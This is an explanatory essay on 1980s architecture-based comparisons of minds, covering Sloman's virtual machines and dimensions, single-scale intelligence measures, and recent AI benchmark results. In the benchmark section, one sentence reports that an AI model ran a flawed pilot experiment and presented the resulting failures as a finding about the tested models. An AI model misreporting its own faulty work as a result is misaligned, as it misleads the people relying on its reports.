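# Architecture-based maps of possible minds in 1980s artificial intelligence and cognitive science

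## What an architecture is, and why AI researchers compared minds by it

In 1984 Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and artificial intelligence (AI) researcher at the University of Sussex in England, published the paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". He proposed that researchers study people, other animals and machines together, as members of one large set of possible systems, and stop looking for "one major boundary" between things with minds and things without (quoted in Ball, *The Book of Minds*, 2022). Many of the differences he wanted them to record were in architecture, the lasting organisation of an information-processing system: its parts, what each part does, and how the parts exchange information and control.

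*Thoughts on Architecture* (Rosenbloom, 2023) traces the word "architecture" from buildings to computers to psychology. A building is a fixed frame whose occupants can move the furniture. A computer architecture is also a fixed frame, chiefly the set of instructions that the machine can carry out, while the programs and data vary. Allen Newell, who worked on both computer design and models of human thought, did much to extend the idea to minds. In a mind, the fixed part is a set of mental mechanisms, while knowledge and skill vary. Rosenbloom writes this as an equation, system = architecture + variations. Under this definition, someone who learns French gains new knowledge but keeps the same architecture. The architecture need only be fixed over the period under study, so the definition allows it to develop as a child grows.

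### One chess program, two computers

Suppose the same chess program runs on two computers with processors from different makers. At the core of the program is an algorithm, a step-by-step method that a person could also follow with pencil and paper. The steps are to list the legal moves, list the opponent's replies to each, score the resulting positions, and choose the move whose worst outcome is least bad. The program is that algorithm written in a particular programming language, together with many smaller decisions, such as how to store the board. Two programmers can therefore start from the same algorithm and write programs that look quite different.

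The two processors may not accept the same basic instructions. A compiler, which is a program that translates other programs, turns the chess program into instructions that suit each of them. The electrical events in the two computers then differ in nearly every detail, yet both play the same chess. They share a virtual machine, which is a machine defined by what its software does and which different hardware can realise. This machine has a board, pieces and threats, but none of these is a physical part of the computer. One computer can also play chess in the morning and do the payroll in the afternoon. As Sloman put it in 1984, "identical computers can have very different characteristics if fed different programs" (also quoted by Ball). In his summary of Sloman's paper, Yampolskiy (2014, *The Universe of Minds*) includes virtual machines as Sloman's suggested tool for analysing minds.

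The architecture of the chess player is the organisation of this virtual machine. One player might have a part that generates moves, a part that scores positions, a store of standard openings, and a part that tracks the time and can stop the search. Without the timing part, the player would have the same search algorithm but a different architecture, and it would behave differently when time ran short. Brian Logan makes a related distinction between an agent's program and the architecture it runs on, in an essay in *From Animals to Robots and Back* (2014), a volume in Sloman's honour edited by Wyatt, Petters and Hogg. In Logan's account, the architecture determines which basic operations the program can use and what happens without the program having to do anything.

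The same piece of software can count as a program or an architecture, depending on the level at which one views it. Rosenbloom points out that a program that stays fixed while its data change is an architecture for whatever runs on top of it. He built his own cognitive architecture, Sigma, on top of another architecture, and some of Sigma's capacities, such as a form of memory for facts, belong to a third layer above both.

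Sloman had worked out most of this before 1984. In *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy*, Sloman (1978) wrote that computational processes may be "markedly decoupled" from the physical processes beneath them. Given enough storage and the right translating programs, any modern digital computer can run what any other can, differing only in speed. Speed matters more than he allowed, because in a timed game the slower computer examines fewer positions and may choose worse moves. Similarly, a mouse that works out where the hawk is one second late has not done the same thing as one that does so in time. So two systems share a virtual machine at some chosen level of detail. Sloman accepted this for chess, writing that a Chinese player and an English player may think through the rules in different languages and still use the same strategies.

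### Functionalism

The chess example carries over to minds only if mental states resemble the states of a virtual machine, as functionalism holds. Functionalism defines a mental state by what causes it, what it leads to, and how it interacts with other states. Fear, for example, is roughly the state that danger sets off and that interrupts other activity and prepares the creature to escape. This definition doesn't require neurons or silicon, so the word can apply to a dog, a person or a robot, and whether it does is a question about how each of them works. Defining fear as an event in a mammal's brain would rule out octopuses and machines without any investigation, and defining it as a private feeling would mean that nobody could check any case but their own.

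Functionalism differs from behaviourism, which deals only in outward behaviour. In the volume edited by Wyatt and colleagues, Margaret Boden, a longtime Sussex colleague of Sloman's, describes how he came to reconsider a view he had rejected as behaviourist. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had treated jealousy as a disposition, comparable to the brittleness of glass. On his account, to call someone jealous is to say what that person will probably do in certain circumstances. After Sloman took up AI, he saw that a disposition could also be a computational mechanism, and that Ryle's dispositions, which triggered one another, were rather like the parts of a program. Two creatures that act alike could then differ inside. In the 1984 paper Sloman still described minds in terms of abilities and dispositions, but, as Ball records, he reminded readers that "some of the behaviour may be internal",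 such as solving a problem.

Sloman came closest to stating the functionalist position in Chapter 5 of his 1978 book. He defined a computer as a mechanism that stores, compares, changes and obeys symbols, whatever it is made of. It could be made of transistors or of some spiritual substance, if there is any. He repeated Boden's remark that even angels jumping on and off pinheads would do. He concluded that learning whether the mind is physical would tell us nothing about how it remembers or decides. He thought that studying the brain could not help much either at so early a stage, because it might explain why a system is slow or breaks down, but not how it can perform the task at all. In a note added in 2001, he wrote that he would change his mind if someone showed that brains can run some virtual machines and not others, but he thought that nobody yet knew enough to show this.

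The standing objection is that a robot could have a state that does everything grief does and still feel nothing. Boden reports Sloman's later answer, which is that feelings are intermediate states inside the virtual machine, some of which the system can notice and describe. This is a functional account, so it will not satisfy critics who think that function leaves feeling out. If they are right, a map of minds drawn by function could put two systems in the same place although only one of them feels anything. Sloman conceded a narrower point in 1978, that thirst, nausea and the urge to dance to music may be possible only for beings with bodies much like ours. This is compatible with the project, because it is another way in which minds can differ.

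### Sloman's route into AI

Sloman came to this work from philosophy. He began graduate study in mathematics, switched to philosophy, and in 1962 completed an Oxford doctorate defending Immanuel Kant's claim that mathematical knowledge comes neither from observation nor from definitions alone. He then worked as a philosopher for some years.

Accounts of Sloman's conversion to AI differ slightly. In their foreword, Wyatt and colleagues date his work in the field from 1972, when he went to Edinburgh for a year as a visiting fellow. They quote him as saying he learnt more that year than in any other since he was about four. In the acknowledgements to his 1978 book, Sloman dates his conversion to towards the end of 1969 and credits Max Clowes, whose undergraduate lectures he attended. Clowes told him that people in AI were already doing what he was attempting in his philosophical papers, and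 doing it better. Sloman held out for a while, saying he had drafts to finish, but eventually scrapped them. The two accounts are easy to reconcile, because he really learnt to program in Edinburgh.

Back at Sussex, he was one of the small group that set up an interdisciplinary Cognitive Studies Programme for teaching and research, and he ran a three-year project on computer vision. He did not move to the University of Birmingham until 1991, so Ball is wrong to describe him as a Birmingham computer scientist in 1984. The description is also misleading about the paper because, according to Boden, Sloman has always regarded himself as a philosopher first, though he is a skilled AI programmer, and he was more interested in the mind as a whole than in any device the research might yield.

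### Explaining what is possible

In his 1978 book, Sloman gave his reason for thinking that minds nobody has yet met or built are a proper subject for science. He thought that laws came late in science, though scientists and philosophers commonly described science as a search for them. A law that all Xs are Ys means that nothing can be an X without being a Y, and nobody can look for such limits before knowing what sorts of X there can be. He therefore put other aims first: inventing concepts for thinking of new possibilities, finding out which of these are real, and explaining how they are possible. He considered Robert Boyle's law relating the pressure of a gas to its volume a lesser achievement than the earlier invention of the concepts of pressure and volume.

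Explaining a possibility, in this sense, means offering a theory from which one can derive it. A chemist who knows what bonds each kind of atom can form can work out a vast number of possible compounds, including some that nobody has made. A grammar does the same for sentences, and a computer program does it for behaviour. A program that converses in English explains one way in which conversation is possible, even if it doesn't help predict what anybody will say next. Even something that has happened only once needs explaining. Sloman gave the example of Beethoven's compositions, which are unique but which a human being was still able to write.

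Sloman accepted that no observation can refute a theory that says only that something is possible, because possible things may never happen. By Karl Popper's criterion, which requires a scientific theory to be refutable, such a theory falls outside science. Sloman replied that people can still criticise such theories rationally, and he drew up a list of tests. A good theory makes clear what it covers and what it does not. It explains many different cases in detail, and it loses credit if it also allows for things that nobody can find or produce after repeated attempts. It must not assume the ability that it sets out to explain. He believed that most psychological theories failed because they worked only "in the mind of a sympathetic audience", which filled the gaps without noticing. A program with such a gap fails when someone runs it. Reviewers attacked this chapter, and Sloman was still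 answering them decades later.

A working program shows how something might be done, but people may do it in some other way. Sloman drew this distinction himself, remarking that philosophers are often content to ask "How might X be possible?" where scientists must go on to ask how it is in fact possible. This limitation is a weakness for psychology, since anyone who wants to understand human memory has to find out how people actually remember. It does less damage to a survey of possible minds, which should include any design for memory that works, whether or not any animal uses it.

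Sloman therefore advised philosophers in the book to try to design a working mind, and in chapter 6 he sketched the architecture of one. Boden reads that chapter as an attempt to outline the space of all possible minds, though Sloman's stated aim was only to describe a mechanism that would simulate some important general features of the human mind. He made the broader claim explicitly in notes he added to the online edition between 2001 and 2019. He contrasted "deep science", which extends our understanding of what is possible, with the "shallow science" of correlations, and counted AI as deep science because it explores designs for possible minds. He applied these labels after 1978, but the original argument supports them. He also made some unmarked changes to the old chapters, so the online edition is a better guide to his reasoning in 1978 than to his exact wording.

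### The designer stance

In the same later notes Sloman called his approach the "designer stance" and contrasted it with the "intentional stance" of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose book *Brainstorms* also came out in 1978. Someone who takes the intentional stance towards a chess computer treats it as wanting to win and having beliefs about the board, and predicts the move a rational player with those aims and beliefs would make. This can work very well even if they know nothing about the program. Someone who takes the designer stance asks what mechanisms could produce such play and how to build them.

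Sloman objected that Dennett's method presumes rationality, as Newell's later proposal to describe systems by what they know also did. He argued that a mechanism can be useful even in creatures that are not rational, such as insects and microbes. In 1978 he had already asked how a bee lands on a flower without crashing into it. Crediting the bee with a desire to land and a belief that the flower is close correctly predicts the landing but does not explain how the bee does it. The intentional stance also does not distinguish two chess programs that choose the same sensible moves by different means, a difference that a comparison of architectures has to record. When the program without a clock-watcher loses on time, it loses because that part is missing, not because of anything it wanted or believed.

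Sloman drew this contrast himself, long after the event, and Dennett might well have drawn it differently. Presuming rationality also has the advantage of requiring far less information than a designer's account. An animal has no program to read, so the contributors to the volume edited by Wyatt and colleagues instead ask how a designer might reproduce what the animal does, as Dean Petters describes in his introduction. Any answer is a hypothesis about the animal, and it must still be weighed against other designs that would produce the same behaviour.

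## The case against a single boundary and a single scale of intelligence

Sloman (1984), in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, argued that two common pictures of how minds differ hide most of the differences worth studying. In the first, a line separates things with minds from things without them, and people disagree only about where it runs. René Descartes drew it around human beings in 1637, because he thought that no animal or machine could use language as people do. In the second, minds shade into one another, from the simplest animal to the cleverest person, and any line is a matter of convention. Charles Darwin took this view in *The Descent of Man* (1871), writing that the mental difference between people and the higher animals is "one of degree and not of kind".

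### The argument of 1984

The argument starts from the premise that adults differ from one another and from infants, people differ from chimpanzees and mice, and machines differ from all of these and from one another. Yampolskiy reports that Sloman called all of them "behaving systems" to avoid deciding in advance which ones have minds. Hardly anyone would deny the premise, but it doesn't rule out a continuum, because minds could differ only in degree, as people's heights do.

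The next premise is that the mechanisms already known from computing differ in kind. A program that can store only a single number does not become able to store a sentence with clauses inside clauses when the number is made larger. One can encode a sentence as a very large number, but the program would then need a mechanism for decoding it, which it lacks. Similarly, a program either can change its own instructions or cannot. Sloman listed many more differences, some quantitative and others not.

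The argument also relies on functionalism to link programs to minds. If functionalism is true, differences of kind among virtual machines are also differences of kind among minds. A reader who rejects functionalism can accept everything Sloman wrote about programs without drawing any conclusion about minds.

If there are differences of kind, the space of possible minds is not a continuum, but it could still have a single boundary. If every system able to plan could also talk, remember its past and think about itself, and every other system could do none of these things, the discontinuities would all fall in the same place. The case against a single boundary therefore depends on their falling in different places, and the evidence suggests that they do. Some birds remember thousands of places where they have hidden seeds but have no language, and a chess program looks many moves ahead but perceives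 nothing. In the extracts that Ball prints, Sloman concluded that the space is neither a continuum nor a dichotomy, and that it has "not two but many extremes".

A household thermostat registers the temperature, compares it with a setting, and switches the heating on or off. The AI pioneer John McCarthy had already argued that people may reasonably credit it with beliefs. Someone who believes in a single boundary has to decide whether the thermostat has a mind, while someone who believes in a continuum can say that it has a very small one. Sloman's approach is to describe what it can and cannot do. The thermostat responds to one quantity and has one goal, which somebody else sets. It keeps no record of yesterday's temperatures, cannot represent any room but its own, and cannot put off heating the room to do something more urgent. Someone who knows all this, and knows how the switch works,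 learns nothing more by deciding whether the thermostat has a mind.

Sloman therefore asked researchers to survey what different systems can do, including what they do internally, and to explain these abilities by the virtual machines that produce them. (Yampolskiy labels the second task "exploratory", but he describes explanation.) For a seed-hiding bird, the survey would record how many hiding places it finds again, after how long and with what mistakes. An explanation might be that the bird stores something like a map, or a separate snapshot of the landmarks around each hiding place. The two designs lead to different errors when an experimenter moves some landmarks, so the survey provides evidence for choosing between the explanations.

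### Objections to the argument

Gradual evolution is compatible with discontinuities between minds, as long as they are numerous and mostly small. Darwin's followers can object that evolution and child development both proceed by small steps, so there must be a smooth path from minds without an ability to minds with it. But small steps are still discontinuous. If a programmer changes one line so that an operation repeats until a list is finished instead of running once, a program that could handle only one item can now handle a list of any length. Genes also change in separate units, and a small genetic change could likewise add a new connection.

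Systems that learn by adjusting quantities raise a harder objection. Training an artificial neural network changes the strengths of the connections between its simple units, and these strengths can vary continuously. A network can go from failing at a task to succeeding at it through any number of intermediate stages, without anyone installing a new mechanism. In most of the AI programs that Sloman could draw on in 1984, programmers had written each part by hand, so it is easy to say whether a part is present. He could answer that a network's layout still changes in jumps, since it either has connections that feed its output back into it or does not. This answer supports the claim about architectures but is weaker for abilities, which may well come by degrees even when architectures don't.

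Defenders of a single boundary can also accept every division on Sloman's list and maintain that one matters more than the rest. They usually choose the line between beings that feel something and beings that feel nothing, since on many moral views only beings that feel can be wronged. Sloman's argument shows that there are many divisions, but it doesn't rule out this position. That would take a further argument that the divisions are equally important, or that "feeling" is itself a name for several abilities that can exist without one another. Sloman believed the latter, and he tried to show it in much of his later work on emotion and consciousness.

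### Why many abilities give only a partial order

Whether intelligence has a single scale is a separate question from whether it has a single boundary. Even if every ability varied smoothly, it might be impossible to rank all minds from least to most intelligent.

Two hypothetical minds, A and B, are tested out of ten on navigation and language. A scores 9 in navigation and 0 in language, while B scores 2 and 8. Neither is ahead overall unless somebody decides how much each ability counts, and the scores don't determine that. If navigation has weight w and language has weight 1 − w, A's total is 9w and B's is 2w + 8(1 − w), or 8 − 6w. A therefore leads only if w exceeds 8/15, or about 0.53. With equal weights B wins by 5 to 4.5, but a slight preference for navigation puts A ahead.

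Without weights, the two abilities give only a partial order, which ranks some pairs of minds and leaves others unranked. A third mind that scored 7 in navigation and 0 in language would rank below A on any weights that gave navigation some importance. A thermostat with a timer would rank above a plain thermostat because it can do everything the plain one does and something more. Such cases become rarer as the list of abilities grows. If abilities varied independently and there were no ties, the chance that one of two randomly chosen minds would be ahead in everything would be one in two for two abilities and one in 512 for ten.

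The units cause a further problem. Yampolskiy quotes the Czech computer scientist Ivan Havel, who imagined an "intelligence space" with an axis for every conceivable ability of people or machines. Havel allowed for three sorts of axis, for abilities that can be measured, abilities that can only be ranked, and abilities that are either present or absent. If language can only be ranked, B's 8 means only that B did better than a mind that scored 7. An examiner could just as well have given the same performance a 5, as long as the marks kept all the minds in the same order. Without any change in either mind, A would then win by 4.5 to 3.5 at equal weights.

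Havel's axes all run from less ability to more, but many architectural differences can't be ranked this way. A system that does one thing at a time is not lower than one that does many at once, and each arrangement has drawbacks. So Havel's picture suits Sloman's survey of abilities better than it suits the mechanisms that explain those abilities.

The best evidence for a single scale comes from human beings. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and later researchers have found the same pattern across many kinds of mental tests. A single score therefore predicts a good deal about a person's abilities. But this correlation was found within one species, whose members have nearly the same architecture. A pocket calculator is better than any person at long division but can do nothing outside arithmetic.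 How well a single score describes a wider range of minds depends on which minds are included.

### Moravec's chart of computing power and memory

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, instead charted animals and machines by computing power, in calculations per second, and by memory. Each step along an axis multiplies the quantity, so a simple animal, a desktop computer and a human being fit on the same page.

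Animals have no published specifications, so Moravec had to estimate their positions. He started with the human retina, which detects edges and movement before it sends signals to the brain. Computer vision programs did similar work, and he used them to estimate that the retina performs about a billion calculations per second. The brain has many more neurons than the retina, and the difference in volume is larger still. As a compromise between the two ratios, he multiplied the retina's figure by about 10,000, which gave ten trillion calculations per second for the whole brain. He expected supercomputers to reach this level by 2010 and personal computers by 2030.

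The chart has two axes but works much like a single scale, because most points lie near a diagonal. Engineers tend to build computers with roughly a megabyte of memory for every million instructions per second, so there are few pairs that can't be ranked, such as a fast machine with little memory and a slow one with a lot.

Moravec's chart is a scale of capacity, however, so Sloman's point about identical computers applies to it. A computer that switches from chess to payroll stays at the same point on the chart. In 2002 Japan's Earth Simulator ran at about 35 trillion calculations per second, more than three times Moravec's figure for the brain, but nobody had a program for it that could hold an ordinary conversation. Either Moravec's estimate was too low or the machine lacked the right organisation, and probably both.

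Moravec's answer, that capacity sets a limit, is reasonable. No arrangement of a bee's nervous system will store a human vocabulary, and designs that fail on a small computer may succeed on a large one. Later progress in AI supports this to a considerable extent, since many of the largest gains came when developers trained similar designs with far more computing power. Differences of quantity explain more than a reader of the 1984 paper might expect, but a designer still has to decide what program to run.

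### Universal intelligence

The most exact proposal for a single scale came from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in the set E

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does after any history of events. An environment, μ, is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. The set E contains every environment that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Every environment has some weight,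 but each additional bit halves it, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

This repeats the calculation for A and B, but with infinitely many tests and a rule for choosing the weights. Suppose there were only two environments, one for navigation and one for language, and the marks out of ten were converted to rewards between 0 and 1. If the shortest programs for the two environments are equally long, the weights are equal and B leads. If the navigation program is one bit shorter, navigation counts twice as much as language. Its share of the total weight is then 2/3, which is more than the 8/15 A needs to lead.

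Legg and Hutter's measure has advantages over a list of favourite tests. It applies to any agent, whatever it is made of, and doesn't reward resemblance to human beings. Although Yampolskiy wrote his survey to extend Sloman's project, he took his definition of intelligence from Legg's work. In practice, scores on the measure can only be approximated, because no general method exists for calculating K.

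A deeper difficulty is that the length of the "shortest program" depends on the programming language, or on the reference machine that runs it. Changing the machine changes this length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two machines. Mathematicians can often ignore a fixed amount, but here it appears in an exponent, so a difference of 100 bits could change the relative weight of two environments by a factor of more than 10^24.

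Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any computable policy, however foolish, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as one likes. On such a machine, the shortest programs produce environments that reward exactly this policy and give no further reward once the agent departs from it. AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter had designed to achieve the highest possible score, can do very badly when it is built around one reference machine and scored by another. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, is entirely subjective.

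One can reasonably reply that nobody would choose such a machine in good faith, and that a small, simple one is a natural choice. But the ranking then depends on a judgement about what is natural, and several small machines may be equally good candidates.

The same paper contains a result that is also a problem for partial orders. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, those a computer could simulate. This means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Whenever two policies act differently, some environment rewards what one did and penalizes what the other did. Even the thermostat with a timer loses its advantage, because some environment rewards ignoring the time. A ranking across all computable environments therefore puts no agent above any other unless the environments are weighted.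 Comparisons of ability become informative only when someone specifies which environments matter, and this applies to Sloman's survey as much as to Legg and Hutter's scale.

The problem affects Sloman's second task less, because explaining how a system works does not depend on a choice of rewards. Universal intelligence does not help with this task, since two agents with the same policy get the same score even if one plans each action and the other looks it up in an enormous table.

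### A present-day comparison

Current AI systems provide a practical example. The research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also gives models work of the kind its own staff do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on such work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on the index, but none of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

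Epoch had tested an earlier set of models in the same way and marked their work in percentages. A score is the share of items on a marking scheme that the model's output satisfied (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A model that scores 65% is not necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job, since it may have satisfied the easier items. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with 65% each, but a manager would have rejected or returned the work on every task. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models under test so little text that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models. That round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so a few bad results could move an average considerably.

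The same two models also have different strengths that their overall scores don't show. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 at 164. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics, but on software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. A and B differ in the same way, but by much more. The two-point overall lead means little anyway, because Mantell and Stewart give Fable 5.1 a score of 166.

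The index can still separate a strong model from a weak one when the strong one is better at nearly everything, as it often is, but it is a poor guide to choosing between two models near the top. These results bear only on the idea of a single scale, because they record what the models did, not how they did it. They would be the same whether the two models had different architectures or differed only in training.

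Other benchmarks count different kinds of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they judged it bad at software engineering. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and finance. They deliberately left out government and real estate because they think a test of the most advanced models should concentrate on the work where those models will matter most. They criticise rival benchmarks for choosing fields by their share of the economy. A property company with different priorities would have reason to weight the fields differently.

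## The dimensions proposed in 1984

Comparing minds without a single scale requires a list of the ways they can differ. Yampolskiy drew fifteen such dimensions from Sloman's 1984 paper and listed them without definitions or examples. Some of his labels are puzzling. For example, he contrasts "distributed" with "fundamentally parallel", although a distributed system is one kind of parallel system.

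*Possible Minds* (Bach, 2015), a set of slides for a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists the same fifteen in almost the same words. Bach probably took them from Yampolskiy. His slides keep the odd pairings, and they put the list after a diagram by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and a classification by the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, both of which also come before it in Yampolskiy's survey. The agreement is therefore not independent evidence that every label is true to Sloman's meaning, but the computers of the time and Sloman's other writings make the meaning of most labels fairly clear.

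Yampolskiy did not group the dimensions, but they fall into six groups.

| Group | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Kinds of variation | Quantitative or structural; continuous or discrete |
| Processing and storage | Complexity of stored instructions; serial or parallel; distributed or fundamentally parallel; fixed or re-programmable |
| Coupling to the world | Connected to an environment or not; moving or stationary |
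| Reasoning and modelling | Capable of logical inference or not; capable of modelling others or not; static or dynamic plans |
| Motivation | Goal consistency or goal selection; able to delay goals or not; motives or meta-motives |
| Self-knowledge | Self-aware or not |

### Kinds of variation

"Quantitative" and "structural" describe differences between minds, not individual minds. Two copies of a chess program differ quantitatively if one looks four moves ahead and the other looks six, and structurally if only one has a component that watches the clock.

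"Continuous or discrete" can also be read as describing differences, since some are gradual and others come in jumps. Even on this reading, it differs from the previous distinction. Memory capacity is a quantity, but it increases by whole storage cells. A connection in a neural network may weaken smoothly until it vanishes, which changes the network's structure.

On the other reading, the label describes the systems themselves, and only this reading gives a property that a mind could have. The governor on a steam engine closes the valve a little further for every small rise in speed, so its states vary continuously and it can make very fine corrections without calculating anything. A digital computer moves between separate states, which lets it copy a symbol a million times without the copies drifting from the original.

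### Processing and storage

"Complexity of stored instructions", the only one of the fifteen labels without an opposite, most likely refers to the form of the instructions more than their number. A musical box stores only instructions to play one note after another, and a longer cylinder would add notes without making any of them depend on conditions. A washing machine's controller stores some instructions that do depend on conditions, such as waiting until the water is hot. A full programming language adds repetition and lets one procedure call another, so a short program can sort a list of any length.

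A serial system does one thing at a time. The ordinary computer of 1984 had a single processor that carried out one instruction after another, whereas the eye and brain process all parts of a scene at once. Working in parallel can save time, and it lets an animal watch for danger while it eats. Whether a system counts as parallel depends on the level of description. If a single processor switches among several programs many times a second, the virtual machine has several activities in progress although the hardware has only one. Sloman proposed to compare minds as virtual machines, so such a system should count as parallel if it switches fast enough for the job.

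"Distributed or fundamentally parallel" probably separates two kinds of parallel system. In a distributed system, such as the network joining a bank's branches, each computer can do a recognisable job alone and sends messages to the others. In a fundamentally parallel system, such as the retina or an artificial neural network, many simple units work on the same input together, and no single unit does a recognisable job. The bank can keep serving customers when one branch loses power, and its branches can hold different information. The neural network is better at combining many weak clues, as in recognising a face in poor light.

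A pocket calculator has a fixed program, while a home computer accepts new ones. Re-programming can give a system an ability its maker never thought of. The term does not specify who does the programming. In 1984 it was usually a human programmer, but some programs could alter their own instructions. People can do the equivalent of both, by following someone else's recipe and by working out a better one. Sloman's survey would need to record the two kinds of re-programming separately, because a system that depends on a programmer cannot repair its own methods when no programmer is there.

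### Coupling to the world

A program that proves theorems from axioms typed in at the start has no contact with its surroundings while it runs, whereas a thermostat has constant contact through a sensor and a switch. Such contact lets a system correct its mistakes, as when a thermostat keeps the heating on because the room is still cold. It also means the system may face events that need a prompt response, which a theorem-prover never does.

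A system that moves can also choose what to perceive. A dog that loses sight of a ball behind a sofa can walk round the sofa, while a fixed camera can't see the ball again until it rolls out. Movement also gives a brain more to do. A sea squirt larva swims, but once it settles permanently on a rock, it breaks down much of its nervous system. But this dimension describes the body as much as the mind. Someone who becomes paralysed goes from one side of it to the other without necessarily changing on any other listed dimension.

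### Reasoning and modelling

A system capable of logical inference can derive statements that nobody gave it. Given that the keys are either in the car or the kitchen, and that they are not in the car, it can conclude that they are in the kitchen. A database that only looks up its entries can give that answer only if somebody has already entered it. Inference saves a great deal of storage and lets a system answer questions that its makers did not foresee.

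Modelling others means representing what another agent wants, believes or is likely to do. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published a well-known test of this in 1983. They told children about a boy called Maxi, who left his chocolate in one cupboard and went out, and whose mother then moved it to another. The children had to show where Maxi would look for it when he came back. None of the youngest, aged three to four, consistently chose the first cupboard, but 86% of those aged six to nine did. The older children could keep Maxi's false belief separate from what they knew themselves, which is also necessary for telling a lie or planning a surprise.

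A chess program is a borderline case. It predicts its opponent's reply, but usually by assuming that the opponent would score every position exactly as the program does. It therefore models a generic opponent but can't set a trap that exploits a particular player's weakness.

Plans are static if the system carries them out as they stand, and dynamic if it can change them on the way. A washing machine completes its cycle even when empty, whereas a driver who meets a closed road looks for another route. Shakey, a wheeled robot developed in California from 1966 to 1972, was an early machine with dynamic plans, because it checked as it went whether the rest of its plan would still work. Such checks take time, so a static plan may be better where surprises are unlikely.

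### Motivation

"Goal consistency" and "goal selection" are not opposites, so this label is the most likely to have lost something in the summary. It may contrast a system whose goals never conflict, perhaps because it has only one, with a system that has to choose among conflicting goals. For example, a thermostat has one temperature to maintain, while a dog may want both to eat the food in its bowl and to avoid the stranger standing beside it. Bach's separate list of human abilities includes coping with inconsistent goals and preferences, which fits this reading. But the label could also contrast goals that stay the same with goals the system picks for itself. Either way, selection lets one system serve several needs but requires some mechanism for choosing.

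To delay a goal, a system must store it while doing something else and retrieve it at the right time. For example, a person who notices at noon that the milk has run out can buy some on the way home. A thermostat cannot delay a goal in this way. A system with this ability can run several errands in one trip, or drop what it is doing in an emergency and return to it afterwards.

Meta-motives are motives about other motives. A smoker who wants a cigarette has a motive, and one who also wants to stop wanting cigarettes has a meta-motive as well, so the two sides of this label can also occur together. A hungry dog presumably wants food without wishing anything about its own hunger. A person with meta-motives can try to change what they will want in future, for example by spending less time with friends who smoke.

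### Self-knowledge

Self-awareness is hard to apply as a dimension because almost every program has some information about itself. In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, Sloman (2010) pointed out that even a test of whether two stores in a processor hold the same value "could be said to use introspection". A program that searches for a proof has to detect whether it has found one. If this kind of information were enough for self-awareness, every organism and nearly every program would qualify, and the dimension would distinguish very few of them.

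He therefore described a more demanding kind of introspection, which requires one part of the system to observe the others while they keep working. This part must summarise many small events in general terms, for instance that a problem is difficult or that the last ten minutes have brought no progress, and store these descriptions so that the system can compare and use them later. Adults do this when they report that they are bored, or that they had not realised they were angry. A system that can't tell it is stuck may repeat the same failed steps indefinitely instead of trying another method or asking for help.

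Sloman published this account 26 years after the 1984 paper, so it is only a guide to what he may have meant then. But he traced the idea to his 1978 book, which gave reasons why self-knowledge would be useful to a robot.

### Four systems compared

MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, became a model for the commercial expert systems of the 1980s. It contained several hundred rules based on the knowledge of specialists in infectious disease. A doctor typed in answers to its questions about a patient, and the program identified the likely bacteria and recommended antibiotics. The table below compares MYCIN with a thermostat, a dog and an adult human on eight of the fifteen dimensions. The entries are illustrative judgements, and several are open to dispute.

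| Dimension | Thermostat | MYCIN | Dog | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works in parallel | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Re-programmable | No | Yes, by programmers | Partly, by training | Yes |
| Connected to an environment | Yes | Only through a keyboard | Yes | Yes |
| Capable of logical inference | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Models others | No | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Delays goals | No | In a limited sense | Yes, for short periods | Yes |
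| Has meta-motives | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Self-aware | No | In a limited sense | Disputed | Yes |

MYCIN delayed goals in the sense that it worked backwards, suspending each goal while it dealt with the one it depended on. To recommend a drug, it first had to identify the bacteria, which might require finding out where the sample came from. But the rules determined this order, and MYCIN could not put one patient aside when a more urgent one arrived.

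MYCIN also had an unusual amount of information about its own reasoning. If a doctor answered one of its questions by typing "why", it displayed the rule it was trying to apply, and it could show afterwards how it had reached a conclusion. Sloman observed that rule-based programs need information about which rules apply at a given moment, but he classed this as temporary information that is lost once the program has made its choice. MYCIN is a partial exception, because it kept a record of the rules it had used. However, no part of it monitored the reasoning in progress, and it could not detect that a case was unusually hard. It therefore met one of Sloman's requirements but not the others, a difference that a yes-or-no classification would hide.

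The evidence on inference in dogs is ambiguous. In 2004 researchers in Leipzig reported on Rico, a border collie who knew the names of about 200 objects. When he heard a new name, he usually fetched the one unfamiliar object from among several familiar ones. He may have worked out that the new name could not belong to any object he knew, or he may just have liked new objects.

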